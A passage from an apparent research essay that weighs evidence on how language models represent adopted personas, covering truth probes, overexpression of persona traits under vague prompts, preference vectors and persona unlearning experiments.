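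Sturgeon and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence against a strong persona-relative account, since their models played historical figures convincingly while the probe still scored the figures' false beliefs as false. They measured most statements in the user's turn, where a persona may be inactive, but moving the statements to the model's turn didn't significantly change the results. It may matter more that their system prompts described a person, while Lampinen and colleagues' conversations showed the model defending particular claims over several turns. If making a claim changes the truth marker more than having an identity does, telling a model "You are Mara" would change little by itself, but having it voice seafaring opinions for twenty messages might change more. The studies also used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations.

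### The deflationary reply

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still doubt that overexpression reveals anything about how a model represents an identity. Developers reward models for following instructions, and a visible persona is easy to recognize as compliance. Operators also write vague prompts, which may not say when to stop showing a trait. A model that was never told when to stop, and was rewarded more for showing a trait than for holding it back, would overexpress Mara's traits whichever of these accounts is correct.

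Much of the evidence supports this reply. The selective prompt in *BenchPreS* prevented most of Gemini 3 Pro's misapplied preferences, so vague instructions caused most of them. The goblin case shows that a reward can strengthen a mannerism. Chat models' survey answers have lost variety, which suggests that later training adds some of the stereotyping.

Gilg and colleagues tested a related objection, that their preference vector only measures compliance with the persona prompt. If it did, strengthening it should push the evil persona towards harmful tasks. Instead, the effect depended on which task they strengthened it on, and they could make the evil persona choose the helpful task. A probe trained on an ordinary Llama model also predicted the preferences of models with trained-in characters, which had no persona prompt to comply with. They acknowledge that the vector might still reflect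 how salient a task is. The tests also cover only choices between tasks, so they don't rule out that a model repeats a catchphrase in every reply simply because it is complying with its prompt.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* tests whether a persona is just a set of stock replies. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop producing particular impolite answers. With one method, a measure of how much of each answer the model could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model gave other rude answers instead, and its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 on a scale where 100 means no impoliteness. However, it could still predict 80% of the words in the old answers when given the preceding words, so the training had only partly suppressed them.

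The deflationary reply would be less plausible if a model kept exaggerating under a clear prompt even though nobody had rewarded it for displaying personas. DeepSeek V3.2 meets the first condition, since it still misapplied many preferences under the selective prompt, but its training probably rewarded following instructions. A base model would be a better test. A researcher could have one continue a dialogue with Mara, with and without a sentence limiting the sea talk, and compare its replies with those of the chat model built from it, which none of these studies does.

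The deflationary reply may explain why models exaggerate, but it doesn't explain which traits they exaggerate. A vague prompt leaves traits unspecified, and a reward for visible traits encourages the model to supply them, but neither determines which ones it supplies. When Gemma associated a janitor with grit and hard work, for example, it must have drawn on what it had already learned about janitors. Even a deflationary explanation therefore needs an account of the characters a model has learned.
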